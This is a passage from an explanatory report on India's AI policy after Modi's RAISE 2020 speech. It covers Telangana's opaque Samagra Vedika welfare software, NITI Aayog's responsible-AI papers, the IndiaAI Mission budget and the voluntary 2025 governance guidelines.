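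The state denied that the system was opaque. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in its IT department, told the reporters that the old in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that Samagra Vedika was "transparent and accountable". He said departments had tested it and found it very accurate. Corruption was indeed a serious problem in India's ration system. But his department refused to release the source code because Posidex Technologies, which wrote it, had "rights over" it. Amnesty International notes that the Right to Information Act allows disclosure of trade secrets when the public interest is strong enough, and that officials did not consider whether it was. Amnesty then tried to test a similar Posidex product with invented records, but could not afford access.

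Officials were also supposed to make the final decision themselves, much as the Centre for Internet and Society had recommended. They could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, while accepting its result took no extra work. In practice, they often accepted the result even when applicants proved it wrong. Requiring a human to decide is therefore weak protection unless somebody also checks how often the human disagrees with the software.

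In January 2024 the state was still using Samagra Vedika, this time to process applications for new ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

### "A few steps ahead"

Modi's other concern was that machines might overtake people. He said that human creativity and emotions were "our unique advantage over machines", and that even the smartest AI could not solve humanity's problems without human intellect and empathy. He asked how people could keep their "intellectual edge" and said that human intelligence should always stay "a few steps ahead of AI".

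He did not say how people would stay ahead of AI. One way would be to limit what developers build, but he did not suggest this, and it would have been hard to reconcile with his wish to make India a global hub for AI. He seemed to prefer using AI to increase people's own abilities. That might well be useful, but doing sums faster with a calculator does not make a person better at sums than the calculator. It is also unclear what people were supposed to stay ahead in, since computers had already overtaken them in some things by 2020. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997.

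NITI Aayog's draft, the government's main document on responsible AI, covered only "Artificial Narrow Intelligence", meaning systems that do particular tasks, such as reading a medical scan or sorting job applications. It did not deal with machines that might match people at all kinds of tasks.

By late 2026, a single general-purpose model could write software and solve hard mathematical problems, so the most capable systems no longer fitted the draft's category. People were no longer a few steps ahead of AI in some of this work.

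## What became of the programme and the roadmap he promised?

Modi said the National Programme on AI would be "dedicated towards rightful use of AI for solving problems of society", with the support of "all stakeholders". In his closing lines, he said he was sure the next four days of discussion would "help create an Action Roadmap for Responsible AI". The government funded a national AI programme more than three years later, but it does not appear to have published a roadmap under that name.

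### The missing roadmap

The organisers had promised more than Modi did. Four days before the opening, a notice from the Embassy of India, Bogotá, said the summit would "launch an action roadmap" and try to unite countries around a joint plan for using AI in health, education and skills, whereas Modi spoke of that work as still to come.

Officials may have written a roadmap and circulated it internally, or given it another title. But they had a good opportunity to mention it in August 2023, when Sukanta Majumdar, a member of the lower house, asked what principles guided ministries that developed or deployed AI, and what procedures kept their systems safe, fair and transparent. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, said in his reply, which is in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *AI Solution* (2023), that AI was "an evolving field". He listed some things a ministry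 "may" consider, such as its objectives, the readiness of its data and the management of risk. He did not cite a roadmap or mention NITI Aayog's seven principles, which were more than two years old by then.

Majumdar also asked whether the government assessed AI systems before using them and published the results. Chandrasekhar said the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, carried out assessments covering the quality, amount and origin of the data. He added that "these reports are not publicly available" but gave no reason, although Majumdar had asked for one.

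### NITI Aayog's plan for an ethics council

In the year after the summit, NITI Aayog published three documents on responsible AI, which were the nearest thing to a roadmap. The first, *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, was a draft set of slides. Deccan Herald reported that comments were due by 15 December 2020, and NITI Aayog later moved the deadline to 15 January.

It proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology, made up of computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists, civil society groups and industry representatives. The council would keep the principles up to date, fill gaps between regulators and represent India abroad. It would only advise, because NITI Aayog thought existing regulators were best placed to enforce rules.

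The draft proposed a stronger measure for government departments, under which each AI purchase could go to an ethics committee. The committee would weigh the possible harm against the benefits and recommend whether to approve the system. It would stay involved once the system was running. It would protect whistleblowers, keep a record of every review and make sure that people had an affordable way to complain about a decision. NITI Aayog wanted these committees to be "accountable for enforcement of principles", the first time it had said who would be responsible.

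The members would include a data scientist, a lawyer, an expert in the relevant field, a social scientist or ethicist, and someone from the "user community". The last category repeats the July draft's mistake of treating users as the people a system affects. The people affected, such as someone whose ration card an official using the system might cancel, most need a seat.

NITI Aayog was less strict with companies. It thought voluntary self-regulation might be "a good starting point", with compulsory rules only for uses that could significantly harm individuals. Even then, a company might be able to declare its own compliance, depending on the level of risk.

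NITI Aayog published the final version of the principles in February 2021, in its *Approach Document for India Part 1*. The transparency principle says developers should record how a system is designed and works, and open it to outside scrutiny and audit "to the extent possible". Under the accountability principle, everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system is responsible for their own actions. They should assess its likely effects, set up audits and give people a way to complain. These principles are much more specific than Modi's two sentences, but "to the extent possible" leaves room for a department to refuse an audit because the supplier objects, as Telangana did with Samagra Vedika's source code.

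A checklist at the back deals with that problem more directly. It tells buyers to make sure the terms of use let research institutions and audit agencies probe the system, and to set out the supplier's responsibilities in the procurement documents. Amnesty International could have used such a clause when it tried to test the Posidex product. But NITI Aayog meant the checklist only as a voluntary guide.

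The paper also describes a government system with better safeguards than Telangana's. The National Health Authority, which runs India's public health insurance scheme, uses AI to look for fraudulent hospital claims. When the software flags a claim, it sends its reasons to a state anti-fraud unit, which investigates. The patient is treated without delay, and the hospital is paid once the unit has settled the questions. A mistake therefore delays a payment to a hospital, whereas a mistake in Telangana could deprive a poor family of food. In choosing a supplier, the authority reserved 8% of the marks for the ability to learn from feedback and reduce false alarms, and it tied part of the supplier's payment to the share of flagged cases that turned out to be fraud. NITI Aayog gives no error rates, so it is hard to know how well the system worked.

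The paper on putting the principles into practice, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), came out in August 2021. It kept the advisory council and recommended that the government require responsible AI practices in whatever AI it bought and in other high-risk uses. Companies could regulate themselves where the risk was low. Satish and Syal were more hesitant about the ethics committees, suggesting that some projects might have an expert panel, depending on the use, and warning against adding layers of regulation that would slow down purchases.

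None of the three documents has legal force, but the most useful legal point in the August paper rests on a duty that already existed. Satish and Syal cite a 1976 Supreme Court judgment that administrative authorities and tribunals must give "sufficiently clear and explicit reasons" for their orders. They thought a body that automated its decisions would probably need an AI system that could explain them. A citizen could make that argument in court today without relying on the principles.

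They also praised Telangana, along with Tamil Nadu, for having a policy on responsible AI. They did not mention Samagra Vedika.

The government does not seem to have set up the Council for Ethics and Technology. According to *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, a newsletter from the responsible-AI research centre CeRAI, MeitY later told Parliament about a separate advisory group chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser. The group was to develop a framework for responsible AI, which NITI Aayog had already worked on for more than a year. Its members came from universities, industry and government, whereas NITI Aayog had wanted the council to include civil society too.

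### Forty-one months to a budget

The National Programme was also slow to arrive. In March 2021, five months after the speech, the Standing Committee on Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2021-22)* (2021) listed the ministry's schemes for the coming year, with no separate line for an AI programme. Some money for AI may have come from the general research budget, but that budget had fallen from Rs 763 crore to Rs 700 crore.

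The ministry's budget rose by 41%, to Rs 9,721 crore, but the whole increase went to electronics manufacturing and digital payments. The ministry's senior civil servant told the committee that everything else combined would get about Rs 110 crore less than the year before.

The pandemic explains some of the delay. The finance ministry had cut the 2020–21 budget of MeitY, the ministry responsible for the programme, by Rs 1,349 crore, to Rs 5,550 crore. It also limited MeitY's monthly spending to 5% of the original budget from April to October 2020, and this limit was in force when Modi announced the programme. The AI scheme that the finance ministry had cleared in 2019 would have cost Rs 7,000 crore over several years, more than MeitY's revised budget for the year.

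By August 2023 the government was describing the National Programme as under way. Chandrasekhar told Majumdar that the ministry was implementing it under the name "IndiaAI", with four parts: skills, responsible AI, a data management office and a National Centre on AI. Digital India's official web page, *National Program on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the same four parts, but neither the page nor Chandrasekhar's reply gives a budget. Goyal had already announced a national centre in 2019, but the project then stalled.

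Meanwhile, seven expert groups were designing a larger programme, the IndiaAI Mission, and published their first report in October 2023, according to Rajya Sabha (2024). The cabinet approved the mission on 7 March 2024, 41 months after the speech.

It is not entirely clear whether the Mission is the programme Modi had in mind. In PMIndia's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), he spoke of the National Programme and the Mission separately, saying in December 2023 that India had started the first and was "also going to launch an AI mission". But a later ministerial answer to the Lok Sabha calls the Mission a "comprehensive programme for leveraging transformative technologies to foster inclusion", which is almost exactly how Chandrasekhar had described the National Programme. Both used the name IndiaAI and included skills, data and responsible AI. The Mission most likely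 absorbed the earlier programme and gave it proper funding.

MeitY runs the Mission, as Millennium Post's *MeitY's AI ecosystem, multidimensional IndiaAI Mission to ensure India's tech sovereignty* confirms. The scheme is far bigger than the Rs 400 crore plan the ministry had defended against NITI Aayog in 2019.

### Where the money goes

The Mission has a five-year budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore, worth about US$1.25 billion when the cabinet approved it. The breakdown below, which the ministry gave to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, comes from the committee's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The figures show allocations, not how much the ministry has spent.

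| Component | Rs crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, to build Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

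Most of the money is for building an AI industry. The largest item pays for at least 10,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. This spending fits Modi's wish to make India a global hub for AI better than it fits his description of the National Programme. Application development, the part closest to "solving problems of society", gets about a fifteenth of the total.

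Safe and trusted AI gets the least, Rs 20 crore, which is about a fifth of the amount set aside for overheads. Comparing budgets is a little unfair, since chips cost far more than writing guidelines, and a small team could do a lot with that money. But it also has to cover developing technical tools, and the other work the ministry lists under this item includes "self-assessment checklists for innovators". Regular outside audits of government systems across a country of India's size would cost much more.

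The first competition for AI applications, in August 2024, set 13 problems in farming, health care, governance, learning disabilities, and climate change and disaster management. Modi had mentioned almost all of these fields in 2020, but only briefly.

Some of the largest projects belong to other ministries. The agriculture ministry's chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, answers farmers' questions about benefits in 11 regional languages. It handles more than 8,000 questions a day and had answered over 9.5 million by early 2026. In 2025 the ministry also sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 states, to help them decide when to sow. Both projects are much closer to the "big role" Modi saw for AI in agriculture than anything he described in the speech.

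The same ministry told the committee why many farmers were still reluctant to use AI. One concern it listed was that if a system gave bad advice, such as the wrong dose of fertiliser, it was "unclear who is liable" for the lost crop. Asked what it was doing about farmers' concerns, the ministry cited subsidies for drones, tools in local languages, training and work on data ownership. Those may all be worth doing, but more than five years after Modi called accountability "equally important", a ministry with millions of users had no answer on its most basic part, which is who would pay a farmer for a lost crop.

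### Guidelines instead of a law

In 2023 ministers acknowledged the risks of AI but did not want to legislate. That February, ETV Bharat quoted Chandrasekhar as saying AI raised concerns about bias, privacy, "lack of transparency" and "questions about responsibility for harm". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told the lower house that the government was not considering a law, according to *Government not considering to regulate AI growth, says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. He cited NITI Aayog's papers among the government's efforts to promote good practice.

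The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 continued this approach. Their seven principles include accountability and a version of transparency called "understandable by design", which means users and regulators should get clear explanations of how a system works. Under the guidelines, which are voluntary, companies should publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain, and responsibility should depend on each company's role and the risk involved. The drafting committee thought existing laws could deal with most of the risks for now, with amendments where there were gaps.

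Some of those existing laws do bind companies. According to the answer to the Lok Sabha about the Mission, online platforms lose their legal protection for users' posts if they break the government's IT rules, and the 2023 data protection law makes organisations answerable for how they handle personal data. These rules help with harmful posts and leaked records, but they don't give people a general right to know why an algorithm turned them down.

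Waiting to legislate is reasonable in some ways, because AI has changed so quickly that a law written in 2020 would probably have been aimed at the wrong systems, and strict rules can be hardest on small companies. These arguments are weaker for the government's own systems, since a department does not need a new law to publish its assessments or put an audit clause in a contract. NITI Aayog recommended measures of this kind in 2021.

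Modi himself became more specific. At the GPAI summit in December 2023, he proposed watermarks to identify AI-generated content and a mechanism for auditing AI tools. Watermarks provide a narrow kind of transparency, which can warn a voter that a video is fake but can't help a widow find out why the state recorded her as owning a car. The audit proposal comes closer to addressing that problem. At the G7 summit in June 2026, he cited his "MANAV" vision for AI (*manav* is Hindi for "human"), an acronym with one letter standing for accountable governance. This vision was broader again, more like the 2020 speech.

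In its practical work on trust, the government has also paid a lot of attention to deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings. New India Samachar (2026), an official magazine, describes public funding for research at leading institutes on tools to detect them.

### Did the speech make a difference?

Much of what Modi talked about in 2020 happened later in some form, but there is little evidence that it happened because of the speech. NITI Aayog's draft from July 2020, before the summit, already contained all seven of its principles. NITI Aayog said in February 2021 that its consultations had lasted 15 months, so they began in late 2019. It did not credit RAISE 2020 in any of its three later documents. In the foreword to the August paper, its vice-chairman, Rajiv Kumar, cited Modi on the responsible use of technology, but from a speech to the World Economic Forum's Davos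 summit in January 2021.

The 2025 guidelines instead adapt their seven principles from those of a committee on AI in finance that the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, announced in December 2024.

Official accounts of the summit's importance changed quickly. IndiaAI's *How MeitY spearheaded India's AI ambitions in 2020* put RAISE 2020 first in a list of initiatives that had "impacted the lives of millions of Indians". The introduction to the 2026 report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology goes straight from NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy to the IndiaAI Mission, skipping the summit.

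The speech had little effect, if any, on how quickly the programme advanced. MeitY was already working on a cabinet note when Modi spoke, and the cabinet took another three and a half years to approve a mission. His public support may still have helped the National Programme survive while money was short, and a prime minister's speech can influence officials without being mentioned in their documents.

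Translation looks like a better candidate for a result of the summit. Modi endorsed Raj Reddy's suggestion of using AI to bridge India's languages, and within four months the finance minister announced a National Language Translation Mission in her budget speech. It became Bhashini, a MeitY project to build speech-to-speech translation between Indian languages. The timing fits, but the minister's stated reason was to make information about government and policy on the internet available in the major Indian languages. The Standing Committee on Information Technology quotes her announcement but does not connect it with the summit.
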